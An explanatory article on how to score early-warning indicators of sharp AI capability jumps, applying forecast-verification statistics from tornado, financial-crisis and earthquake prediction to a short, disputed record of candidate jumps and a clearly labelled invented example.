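# Scoring AI warning indicators when only a few capability jumps exist

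## What is being scored, and how few jumps are there to score it on?

An AI warning indicator is a measured quantity that, according to its proponents, changes before a sharp rise in AI capability. Such an indicator would be useful because a sharp rise leaves little time to test the new systems, restrict access to them or repair the software they can attack. Proponents usually argue for an indicator by listing past sharp rises, checking whether the indicator moved before each one, and counting how often it moved without a sharp rise following. Meteorologists check storm warnings in much the same way, but they have many storms to check against. AI has had between zero and about ten sharp rises, depending on who counts.

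### The terms

Suppose a laboratory gives every new model the same hard programming problems, with a hundred attempts at each, and records the share of problems the model solves at least once. A researcher there claims that this share rises some months before models start to solve such problems reliably. The share is the *indicator*. An *alarm* occurs when the indicator crosses a threshold fixed by a stated rule, such as a rise of ten percentage points within three months. Without a stated rule, the researcher's claim can't be scored, because almost any curve has some bump before almost any event.

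The *warning window* is the period after an alarm within which a jump counts as signalled. With a six-month window, an alarm in January gets credit for a jump in May but not for one in September. The scorer has to choose the length. A ten-year window would credit nearly every alarm, but the warnings would be of little use. The *lead time* is the time from an alarm to a jump inside its window. A jump with no alarm in the window before it is a *missed jump*, and an alarm with no jump in the window after it is a *false alarm*.

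A *capability jump* is a rise in AI capability well above the earlier trend. One way to measure its size is by how many years ahead of that trend the new level arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of abrupt advances in many technologies by the research group AI Impacts, used this measure. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine came 95 years early. AI Impacts noted any advance that came more than ten years early.

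Looking back at past jumps is meant to establish whether an indicator's alarms carry any information about when jumps come and, if they do, how much notice they give. Counting the jumps that an alarm preceded is not enough, because an indicator that was always in alarm would precede every jump. The indicator has to be compared with a *blind alarm*, one raised at random without regard to the data, which will also sometimes precede a jump by chance.

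### The candidates

AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is the oldest of the usual candidates for a capability jump. It mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures, when every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump equalled three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on whether the extrapolation uses the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The contest had run only twice before, so there is too little data to tell which is right, but all three estimates are below ten years.

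Go came next, in January 2016, when Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". That March, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quoted Diamond but argued that the jump was smaller than it seemed. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program, while a version with a single graphics processor would have rated only slightly above the best existing programs. Its team of 15 to 20 people was also unusually large for computer Go. Rival programs had been improving fast in the preceding months, and in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend to superhuman play within four years, a forecast that was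 off by one year. Brundage granted that the win was perhaps a few years early judged by the reported record, but doubted that it was early after accounting for hardware, data and effort.

The argument over GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI published in 2020, is about what to measure. In a 2021 forum exchange, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one commenter looked at the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the usual pace. The essayist Gwern replied that nobody could have used that test to tell which new skills would appear, and that nobody had predicted them. Gwern also objected to trend-line readings of AlexNet and AlphaGo, arguing that the older methods had stalled and the trend continued only because a new method took over. The first commenter found it a bit suspicious that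 the supposed jumps were in things that are hard to measure. Gwern may well be right about what matters in the world, but a retrospective test can't use a jump that nobody can locate on a measured series, because it has no date to compare with the date of an alarm.

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. That December, the ARC Prize organisation tested a preview of their successor, o3, on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on that test, and the o3 preview scored 75.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later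 noted that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

Broader measures give a less dramatic picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four capability metrics in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). For three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived plus a trend two to three times as steep as before. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a break with any confidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

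A change of slope is harder to score than a single leap because the gain builds up gradually and has no single date. Epoch AI estimates that its capabilities index has grown 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. After a year at the faster pace, the index is eight points above the old trend, which looks like a jump and equals about sixteen months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on a measure of how long a task AI can complete. If an alarm counts as a success when the acceleration follows within six months, an alarm in January 2024 would be a success using the April date but a false alarm using the October date.

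### A jump whose status is still open

The most recent candidate concerns cyberattack skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. In May 2026, AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether the two were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

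AISI had reason for caution because its suite holds only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure how far above the trend the model was. The earlier trend was reasonably firm by comparison, since leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If later models fall on a steeper line that runs through these two models, a scorer would record a change of slope that began at some earlier date. If progress returns to the old pace, the scorer would record a jump in the spring of 2026. An alarm from the summer of 2025 could therefore count as a success in the first case and a false alarm in the second.

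Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes closer to a verdict on one skill, exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test that skill. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but spending on the search had also risen steeply. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better there than earlier tools.

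| Candidate jump | Who has called it a jump | Who has disputed or qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 (AlexNet) | Gwern, against the trend-line reading | AI Impacts: three to six years early, under its ten-year bar |
| Go, 2016 (AlphaGo) | Jon Diamond of the British Go Association | Brundage: hardware, data and effort explain much of it |
| Large language models, 2020 (GPT-3) | Gwern, for its unpredicted skills | Another commenter in the same exchange: one or two years early |
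| Reasoning models, late 2024 | ARC Prize; Epoch AI on three of four metrics | Ho and colleagues: only slightly above a straight-line forecast |
| Cyberattack skills, spring 2026 | Epoch AI, for exploit development | AISI: too early to tell a break from a new trend |

### From almost none to perhaps ten

How many of these jumps count depends mostly on the size threshold. None qualifies at ten years. AI Impacts examined two AI cases, image recognition and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and found no jump of that size in either. AlexNet qualifies at three years, and AlphaGo might. GPT-3 qualifies at one year, as do the reasoning models once enough time has passed. Mythos Preview qualifies at six months on the central estimate, though the interval around that estimate extends well below six months.

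A more generous count could split the rows, treating o1 and o3 as separate jumps, and likewise Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It could also add GPT-2, which shocked at least one participant in the 2021 exchange. Programs that play Atari video games could count too, since they went through the range of human performance very quickly, around 2014 and 2015 by Brundage's account. That makes nine jumps, and a tenth would not be hard to find. But splitting the rows adds less than it appears to, because only three months separate o1 from the o3 preview, and a single six-month alarm could cover both.

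Any one indicator can be scored on even fewer jumps, because it needs data from before each jump. Epoch AI's capabilities index, one of the longer series of its kind, goes back to March 2022. An indicator built on it could be scored on only two of the five candidate jumps in the table.

### An invented record

Because the real record is so short and disputed, the arithmetic of scoring is easier to follow with made-up numbers. No real indicator produced the record below, and its jumps don't correspond to real events.

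| Feature of the invented record | Value |
|---|---|
| Length | 120 months |
| Capability jumps | 5, at least six months apart |
| Alarms | 8, none overlapping, each standing for six months |
| Alarms that preceded a jump | 4 |
| Lead times of those four alarms | 1, 2, 4 and 5 months |
| Missed jumps | 1 |
| False alarms | 4 |

Each alarm stands for six months, which is also its warning window, so a jump counts as signalled if it comes while an alarm is standing. The alarms and jumps are spaced so that an alarm can signal at most one jump and no jump is signalled twice. Together, the eight alarms cover 48 of the 120 months.

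The invented record has five jumps in ten years, about as many as the table of real candidates lists over fourteen. It is otherwise much easier to work with than the real record. Everyone agrees which events in it were jumps and in which month each happened, and a single indicator ran under the same rule throughout.

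## How should missed jumps and alarms with no jump after them be counted?

At any moment an indicator is either in alarm or silent, and a jump either follows within the warning window or doesn't. That makes four possible outcomes, which weather forecasters set out in a two-by-two table.

| | A jump follows | No jump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | hits (a) | false alarms (b) |
| No alarm | missed jumps (c) | correct silences (d) |

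The usual scores are ratios of these four counts. The *hit rate*, a/(a + c), is the share of jumps that an alarm preceded. The *false-alarm ratio*, b/(a + b), is the share of alarms that no jump followed. The *false-alarm rate*, b/(b + d), is the share of occasions without a jump that had an alarm. It can be tiny even when most alarms are false, because the denominator includes every occasion without a jump. The *critical success index*, a/(a + b + c), is the share of hits among all hits, false alarms and missed jumps. It equals 1 for a perfect indicator, and correct silences don't affect it.

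These names vary between agencies. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Hazards Assessment Verification for Severe Storms* (2008) defines "hit rate" as (a + d)/(a + b + c + d), the share of all forecasts that were right. Most people would call that accuracy, and it is nearly useless for rare events.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard demonstration dates from 1884, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the full account. From March to May that year, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so he was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

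Finley did less well on the other measures. His hit rate was 55% and his false-alarm ratio was 72%, though his false-alarm rate was only 2.6%. The ratio divides his 72 false alarms by his 100 tornado forecasts, while the rate divides them by the 2,752 occasions with no tornado. His critical success index, a measure Gilbert devised under another name, was 0.23.

Gilbert also wanted to remove lucky hits. A hundred tornado forecasts scattered at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, would produce 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits on average. Subtracting 1.8 from both the numerator and denominator of the index lowers it to 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce preferred to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley a score of 0.52.

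False alarms lower Gilbert's corrected score much more than Peirce's. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms with the same 28 hits, Gilbert's score would have dropped from 0.22 to 0.13, but Peirce's only from 0.52 to 0.50. The Australian research centre CAWCR notes that Peirce's score tends toward the plain hit rate when events are this rare. If a proponent reported only Peirce's score for an AI indicator, the indicator could raise twice as many false alarms and score almost the same.

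### Correct silences have no natural count

Finley had 2,680 correct silences because he made one forecast per district per period. If he had split each period in two, he would have had about twice as many. An AI indicator that runs continuously has no set forecast periods, so the scorer has to choose them. An indicator that never raises an alarm during the 120 months of the invented record is right in 115 of them, or 96%, if scored by month, and right 99.9% of the time if scored by day.

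Tornado forecasters still have this problem. Greg Stumpf, in an article for the US weather agency NOAA, scores warnings minute by minute on a map grid and counts every point with neither a warning nor a nearby tornado as a correct silence. He can also leave out points where the radar echo is weak, on the view that forecasters deserve no credit for staying silent under a clear sky. Each choice changes d and every score that uses it. Glahn (2005) likewise held in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future* that someone has to define a condition for handling the large number of possible "no" cases.

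The critical success index avoids the problem by leaving d out. Another solution is to measure quiet time instead of counting quiet occasions. *Targeted Event Detection* (Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban, 2010) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of quiet time during which the detector is in alarm. That share stays nearly the same whether time is measured in days or months. *Leakage-Safe Benchmark Design for Market-Stress Early Warning* (Liu, 2026), a preprint on stock-market warnings, counts false alarms per year, which is easier to picture. The invented record has four false alarms in 90 quiet months, or about one every two years.

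### The invented record, counted twice

If we count by episodes, the invented indicator signalled four of the five jumps, and four of its eight alarms were false. This gives a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm ratio of 50% and a critical success index of 4/9, or 0.44.

Economists who study currency crises usually count by months. In the *signals approach* of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, a quantity such as exports signals a crisis when it crosses a threshold, and the warning window is 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt and extended the system at the US Federal Reserve. Every month of the record goes into one of the four cells, depending on whether the indicator was signalling that month and whether a crisis followed within the window. The headline score is the *noise-to-signal ratio*:

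[b/(b + d)] / [a/(a + c)]

The ratio is the share of quiet months under alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis months under alarm. If it is 1, alarms are just as common in quiet times as before a crisis, so they carry no information. Edison treated indicators with a ratio of 1 or more as poor, and four of the 14 indicators in her replication of the original study were in that group.

In the invented record, the six months before each of the five jumps give 30 pre-jump months and leave 90 quiet ones. Each alarm lasts six months. An alarm that comes four months before a jump covers four pre-jump months, so the four successful alarms, with lead times of 1, 2, 4 and 5 months, cover 12 in total. Their other 12 months come after the jumps and count as quiet, as do all 24 months of the four false alarms, because none of these months falls in the six months before another jump. Alarms therefore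 cover 12 of the 30 pre-jump months (40%) and 36 of the 90 quiet months (40%), so the noise-to-signal ratio is 1.

| Measure | By episodes | By months |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (a) | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms (b) | 4 | 36 |
| Misses (c) | 1 | 18 |
| Correct silences (d) | no natural count | 54 |
| a/(a + c) | 80% | 40% |
| b/(a + b) | 50% | 75% |
| b/(b + d) | none | 40% |
| Critical success index | 0.44 | 0.18 |

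### Why the two counts disagree

Both counts are correct. The episode count includes each alarm once, when it starts. A jump followed within six months of four of the eight alarms, while a month picked at random from the record had a one-in-four chance of being followed by a jump that soon, so a new alarm had some predictive value. The month count includes the same alarm in all six of its months, and jumps followed the later months less often.

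| Month of the alarm | Alarms with a jump still to come within six months |
|---|---|
| First | 4 of 8 |
| Second | 3 of 8 |
| Third | 2 of 8 |
| Fourth | 2 of 8 |
| Fifth | 1 of 8 |
| Sixth | 0 of 8 |

The first two months beat the one-in-four background, the last two fall below it, and the average is exactly one in four.

Part of that decline comes from the rule that an alarm stays on for six months even if the jump comes sooner, though nobody keeps preparing for a jump that has already come. If the scorer ends each alarm when its jump arrives, quiet months under alarm fall from 36 to 24 and the ratio drops to 0.67. Alarms raised blindly would also score below 1, at roughly 0.85, because some would happen to precede jumps and end early too. The indicator, which looked useless under the standard count, then looks somewhat better than blind alarms.

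The episode count suits someone who acts once per alarm, such as a laboratory that starts a round of security tests when an alarm begins. The month count suits someone who checks the indicator every month and spends resources in each month on alert. It also stops an indicator from scoring well by staying in alarm for years. A report should give both counts, together with alarm coverage, which is 48 of 120 months here.

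The same disagreement appears in real data. In Edison's enlarged sample of 28 countries and 91 crises, the real exchange rate ranked first among the indicators by noise-to-signal ratio but fifteenth by the share of crises preceded by at least one signal. The currency had been overvalued for a long time before some crises, so the indicator gave months of correct signals, but it gave none before many others.

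An indicator can also have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss most jumps. Suppose five jumps occur in ten years, and the indicator raises only one alarm, which starts a month before one of the jumps and ends when that jump arrives. The alarm is never on during a quiet month, so the ratio is zero, even though the indicator misses four of the five jumps.

### Do not mix the two counts

Counting hits by jump and false alarms by month can make a blind alarm look skilful. Stuetzle and colleagues illustrate this with a blind alarm they call a "monkey", which sounds with a fixed probability at each time step. (They score detectors that should react soon after an event starts, but the arithmetic is the same for a window before it.) If the monkey sounds in 10% of months, its false-alarm rate is 10%, but the chance that it sounds at least once in a given six-month window is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.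 With a 24-month window, the chance is 92%.

Edison found that export growth signalled at least once before 72% of the 89 crises for which she had data, the second-best result by that criterion. But export growth signals when it is in the lowest 10% of its range, and an indicator that signalled at random equally often would have signalled at least once before 92% of crises.

The comparison puts export growth at a disadvantage, though, because its signals come in runs while the monkey's are scattered, and a run of twelve signals catches few more crises than a single one. Stuetzle and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. At moderate false-alarm rates, a detector with some ability to recognise events did worse than the monkey because its alarms came in clusters. When they redrew the data at each step to remove the clustering, the detector did better than the monkey throughout.

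The blind alarm therefore has to sound in runs of the same length as the indicator's. In the invented record, that means placing eight six-month alarms at random. They would cover 40% of the record and catch two of the five jumps on average, while the indicator caught four. A statistical test is needed to tell whether luck alone could explain the difference.

### Rules for ambiguous alarms

Some alarms don't clearly belong in any cell. The scorer should set the rules for them before looking at the record, because with eight alarms and five jumps, reclassifying one alarm can change a score by 20 percentage points.

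An indicator that hovers near its threshold may cross it three times in the four months before a jump. Counting each crossing as a successful alarm lowers the false-alarm ratio, even though there was only one jump to predict. If the indicator also gave three isolated false alarms elsewhere, the ratio is 3/6, or 50%, with the crossings counted separately and 3/4, or 75%, with them merged. A crossing during a standing alarm therefore shouldn't count, and the lead time should run from the first crossing. If the indicator is still above the threshold when the six months are up, a new alarm should begin, so that two years above the threshold without a jump count as four false alarms instead of one.

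Some alarms are still open when the record ends. An alarm from July 2026 with a six-month window can't be counted as false before January 2027, but it can be counted as a success as soon as a jump follows. If the scorer counts recent alarms that have succeeded and leaves out those still open, the false-alarm ratio comes out too low. It is safer to leave every alarm from the last six months of the record out of that ratio, whatever has happened since. The hit rate can still include jumps from those months, because the record covers the full six months before each one. It should leave out jumps from the first six months of the record, because the record covers only part of the six months before them.

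If the missed jump in the invented record had come seven months after one of the false alarms, a six-month window would count this near miss against the indicator twice, as a false alarm and as a missed jump. A seven-month window would raise the hit rate from 80% to 100% and lower the false-alarm ratio from 50% to 37.5%. The month count would give the near miss partial credit even with the six-month window, because five of the alarm's six months fall within six months of the jump. This would lower the noise-to-signal ratio from 1 to 0.61.

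Finley's critics had the same argument about distance. H. A. Hazen complained that Gilbert's method ignored how far outside a district a tornado struck, and proposed weighting by distance. Curtis checked the forecasts for June 1885 and found that counting adjacent districts together raised the critical success index from 0.21 to 0.40. H. H. Clayton, whom Murphy also quotes, accepted some latitude but wanted it "definitely stated so as to eliminate entirely the influence of personal judgment". For AI indicators, that means fixing the window in advance and giving no credit outside it. The scorer can add results for a shorter and a longer window, provided the blind alarm is scored with the same windows. For example, lengthening the window from six months to seven raises the blind alarm's coverage from 40% to 47%.

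An alarm may be followed by a rise too small to count as a jump. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews a similar difficulty in ecology. Some ecosystems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they collapse, and ecologists use that slowing as a warning. But the same slowing can precede a smooth and harmless change, and some collapses come without it. An alarm with no collapse after it may therefore reflect a real change in the system rather than a statistical fluke.

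An AI indicator could likewise move before a mild acceleration that is too small to count as a jump. That alarm should count as false, because anyone who acted on it prepared for something that didn't come. The scorer should still record what happened, to show whether the alarm was a fluke, which would require more data, or a response to a real but harmless change, which would require a different indicator.

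Suppose a laboratory sees an alarm and postpones a large training run, and no jump follows. The alarm may have been wrong, or the postponement may have prevented the jump, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the run had gone ahead. If such alarms counted as hits, an indicator whose users always acted on it would never have a false alarm counted against it.

The scorer should first check whether the action could have changed the outcome. Restricting access to a model or repairing vulnerable software limits the harm from a jump but doesn't stop it, so those alarms can be scored as usual. If a laboratory instead slowed development, the scorer should mark the alarm at the time, before anyone knows what followed, and compute the scores with and without it. If one of the four false alarms in the invented record were of this kind, the false-alarm ratio would be 50% with it and 43%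 (3/7) without it. The second calculation can also subtract a documented delay from the time between an alarm and a jump. A jump nine months after an alarm would fall inside the window if the laboratory had postponed the relevant run by four months.

### Putting a price on misses

None of the measures so far reflects how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the scorer raises the invented indicator's threshold, leaving three alarms: the ones four and five months before a jump, and one of the false alarms.

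| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 8 | 3 |
| Jumps missed | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Quiet months under alarm | 36 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 1 | 0.33 |

The signals approach picks the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which here is the higher one. The lower threshold catches two more jumps but adds 27 months of false alarm, or 13.5 months per extra jump. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed jump does more harm than 13.5 months of false alarm.

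A weighted loss puts the same comparison into a formula:

L = w × (share of jumps missed) + (1 − w) × (share of quiet time under alarm)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w counts misses more heavily. With w = 0.3, the loss is 0.34 at the lower threshold and 0.25 at the higher one, so the higher threshold is better. With w = 0.6, the losses are 0.28 and 0.40, so the lower threshold is better. The better threshold changes at w = 3/7, or about 0.43.

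*Usefulness* compares this loss with the smallest loss a person could get by ignoring the indicator. Someone who never raises an alarm misses every jump and loses w, while someone who always keeps an alarm raised loses 1 − w. An indicator is useful only if its loss, L, is below the smaller of these, so its usefulness is min(w, 1 − w) − L. With w = 0.3, the higher threshold has a usefulness of 0.05 and the lower one −0.04, which is worse than never raising an alarm. With w = 0.6, the lower threshold has a usefulness of 0.12 and the higher one zero.

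The economists Alessi and Detken proposed a usefulness measure of this kind in 2011. O'Brien and Wosser used it alongside noise-to-signal ratios in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises* to choose variables for a system covering 27 developed economies.

The weight is hard to interpret on its own because it multiplies shares with different denominators. In the invented record, w = 0.6 makes one missed jump as bad as 27 quiet months under alarm, while w = 0.3 makes it as bad as about eight. People who have to act on the alarms can sensibly debate those figures, and should do so before anyone computes the scores. Choosing the threshold on the same record used for scoring also inflates the indicator's score, whatever the weight.

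Liu's preprint compares three main models under 32 combinations of data, forecast horizon, crash definition and other settings, and their ranking changes from one combination to another. Models that did well on standard statistical scores were not always preferable once false alarms and lead time were taken into account.

### How many false alarms are tolerable?

The case for accepting many false alarms is old. Nichols argued in 1890, in a paper that Murphy summarises, that the more a correct warning is worth compared with the harm of a wrong one, "the smaller is the degree of probability that will justify a prediction". A probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast. If a capability jump leaves little time to repair the software it endangers, and a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of extra testing, even an indicator whose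 alarms are wrong three times out of four could be worth using.

Nichols also saw the main objection, that failed predictions can discredit the forecaster. The Signal Corps banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts after 1886 because its chief thought public fear would eventually do more harm than the storms. Liu raises a more practical worry, that there can be more alarms than the people monitoring them can handle. None of this gives a figure for how fast trust declines, but we can calculate how fast it would have to decline to change the choice of threshold.

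Suppose each false alarm permanently loses some fraction of the people who still respond, and successful alarms win nobody back. At the lower threshold, one false alarm comes before each of the four hits. At the higher threshold, a single false alarm comes before the two hits. If every false alarm loses 10% of the remaining audience, the lower threshold gives the equivalent of 3.1 fully heeded warnings and the higher one gives 1.8. The higher threshold gives more only if each false alarm loses more than about 46%. If all four false alarms at the lower threshold come before the first hit, that figure falls to about 21%.

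False alarms therefore do the most damage when they come early, and a new AI indicator has no past successes to offset them. Nichols's remedy was to state the uncertainty along with the forecast. Four of the invented indicator's eight alarms were followed by a jump, so its alarms could be worded as "about an even chance of a jump within six months". A single six-month period without a jump would then not prove the warning wrong.

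## How much can five jumps show about an indicator?

The invented indicator signalled four of its five jumps, while blind alarms that were also active for 48 months would have caught two on average. The two extra jumps could reflect skill or luck, because scores based on only five jumps vary a great deal by chance.

### How far off the observed rates could be

The indicator's observed hit rate is 80%. Its *true hit rate* is the share of jumps it would signal in the long run if jumps of the same kind kept coming. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

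The cautious choice is the *Clopper-Pearson*, or *exact*, interval, which runs from 28% to 99% for four hits in five. Its lower end, L, is the true hit rate at which four or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time. The probability of four hits is 5L⁴(1 − L) and the probability of five is L⁵, and these add up to 0.025 when L is 0.28. The upper end, U, is the rate at which four or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time, so 1 − U⁵ = 0.025 and U is 0.9949.

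*Wilson's* interval is narrower, from 38% to 96%. It replaces the actual distribution of hits with a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and it contains every rate p for which

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/5)

The square root is the standard error of the observed hit rate if p were the true rate. A smooth curve fits badly when the number of hits can only be a whole number from 0 to 5. At the lower end of Wilson's interval, the curve implies a 2.5% chance of matching or beating the indicator's four hits, but the real chance is 7%.

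The exact interval avoids that error. It contains the true hit rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but because hits come in whole numbers, it usually does so more often than intended. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that "exact" describes the distribution behind the interval, not how often the interval is right. If the true hit rate is 80%, the exact interval from five jumps contains it 99.3% of the time, and the Wilson interval contains it 94.2% of the time.

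Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one for small samples. They warn against the *Wald* interval found in many textbooks, which computes the standard error from the observed rate. For four hits in five jumps, the Wald interval runs from 45% to an impossible 115%. Choosing between Wilson's interval and the exact one makes little difference here, because both include 40%, the hit rate of a blind alarm, though Wilson's only just does.

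The indicator's other scores are no more precise. Four of its eight alarms were false, and the exact interval for its long-run false-alarm ratio runs from 16% to 84%.

The usual model for the number of false alarms per year is the *Poisson* distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Four or more false alarms in ten years would occur 2.5% of the time if the average were 1.1 per decade, and four or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were 10.2. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.1 to 1.0 false alarms a year, or 0.15 to 1.4 per year of quiet time, since only 90 of the 120 months were quiet. A laboratory planning to run extra security tests after every alarm could not tell from this record whether to expect an unnecessary round of tests every year or every nine years.

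### What a blind alarm would score

Suppose the indicator has no skill, and its alarms are on for 48 of the 120 months regardless of when jumps occur. A jump in a random month then has a 48/120, or 0.4, chance of occurring during an alarm. If the five jumps occur independently, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution.

| Hits out of 5 | Probability for a blind alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 |
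| 1 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.346 |
| 3 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.010 |

A blind alarm has a 0.087 probability of scoring at least four hits, or about one in eleven. By the usual convention, a result is *significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as good no more than 5% of the time, so the invented indicator's result narrowly misses significance.

This calculation holds the alarms fixed and places the jumps at random. A scorer could instead hold the jumps fixed and place the eight alarms at random. The probability then drops to roughly 0.07, because an alarm that has caught one jump can't catch another, but the indicator still fails.

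The indicator passes if the scorer makes the common mistake of ending each alarm when its jump arrives. The four successful alarms then cover 12 months instead of 24, so alarm coverage falls from 40% to 30%, and the probability of at least four hits by chance falls to 0.031.

But this test uses coverage only as the chance that a blind alarm catches a jump. A blind alarm announced for six months catches any jump in those six months, so its chance is still 40%. If the scorer ended blind alarms early in the same way, they would cover about 35% of the record and still catch 40% of the jumps.

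Coverage is easy to add up here because the invented alarms don't overlap. Some indicators instead give momentary signals, each followed by a warning window of W months, and those windows can overlap. The right comparison for them is the "monkey" of Stuetzle and colleagues. If it signals at random with probability a in each month, it catches a jump with probability

1 − (1 − a)^W

With a six-month window, an indicator that signals at random in 8% of months catches 39% of jumps, about the same share as the eight blind six-month alarms.

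### What one disputed jump does to the result

Every candidate jump in AI is disputed, so a scorer may have to add or drop one. The rows below show how much that can change the result for the invented record. The same alarms, covering 40% of the record, are used in each row.

| Change to the record | Jumps signalled | Hit rate | Chance that a blind alarm does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.087 |
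| Drop the missed jump | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.026 |
| Add a jump during a false alarm | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.041 |
| Drop a signalled jump | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.18 |
| Add a missed jump | 4 of 6 | 67% | 0.18 |

Judging a single event differently can make the indicator look significant or unremarkable, so proponents and critics could each get the result they want without changing the indicator.

Earthquake prediction has had disputes of this kind. M8 is an algorithm that watches for unusual patterns of smaller earthquakes and declares alarms over large circular areas. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* (Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues, 1999) reported that five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above struck the test area between 1992 and 1997 and that M8 had predicted all five. Its alarms covered 36% of the space and time in the test, so random alarms with the same coverage would have caught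 all five with a probability of 0.36⁵, or 0.6%.

Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, later rechecked the list of target earthquakes and left out one that struck near Iturup, in the Kuril Islands, in 1995. M8's website counted it as a success because the catalogue gave its magnitude as 8.0 until 1997, but the revised figure was 7.9. Their list has only four target earthquakes for those years, all predicted. The probability of getting four out of four by chance at the same coverage is 1.7%, which is still a good result but no longer passes a 1% test.

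Even 18 earthquakes were too few for a stable result. Molchan and Romashkova found that M8 predicted 10 of the 18 earthquakes from magnitude 8.0 up to 8.5 between 1992 and 2009. Using a cautious estimate of coverage, they put the probability of doing this well by chance at 6.4%. They calculated that one more earthquake would lower this to 3.8% if M8 predicted it and raise it to 9.4% if M8 missed it.

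The alarms can be disputed too. Reverse Tracing of Precursors, another earthquake algorithm, became well known in 2003 after its developers claimed two successful predictions. Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, found that the developers had first presented one of those alarms as a match for an earlier earthquake, and that the memo announcing the other gave no explicit time window. The developers declared a later alarm only after its earthquake had happened, because their data arrived late. The algorithm showed significant skill when the disputed alarms and earthquakes were included, but Zechar and Zhuang judged it "marginally unsuccessful" without them.

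### The Molchan diagram

Earthquake forecasters score an indicator on a chart named after the seismologist G. Molchan. The horizontal axis shows the share of the record under alarm, and the vertical axis shows the share of events missed. A forecaster who never raises an alarm is at the top left, with no coverage and every event missed, and a permanent alarm is at the bottom right. Alarms raised at random fall, on average, on the straight line between these corners. For example, random alarms that cover 40% of the record miss an average of 60% of events.

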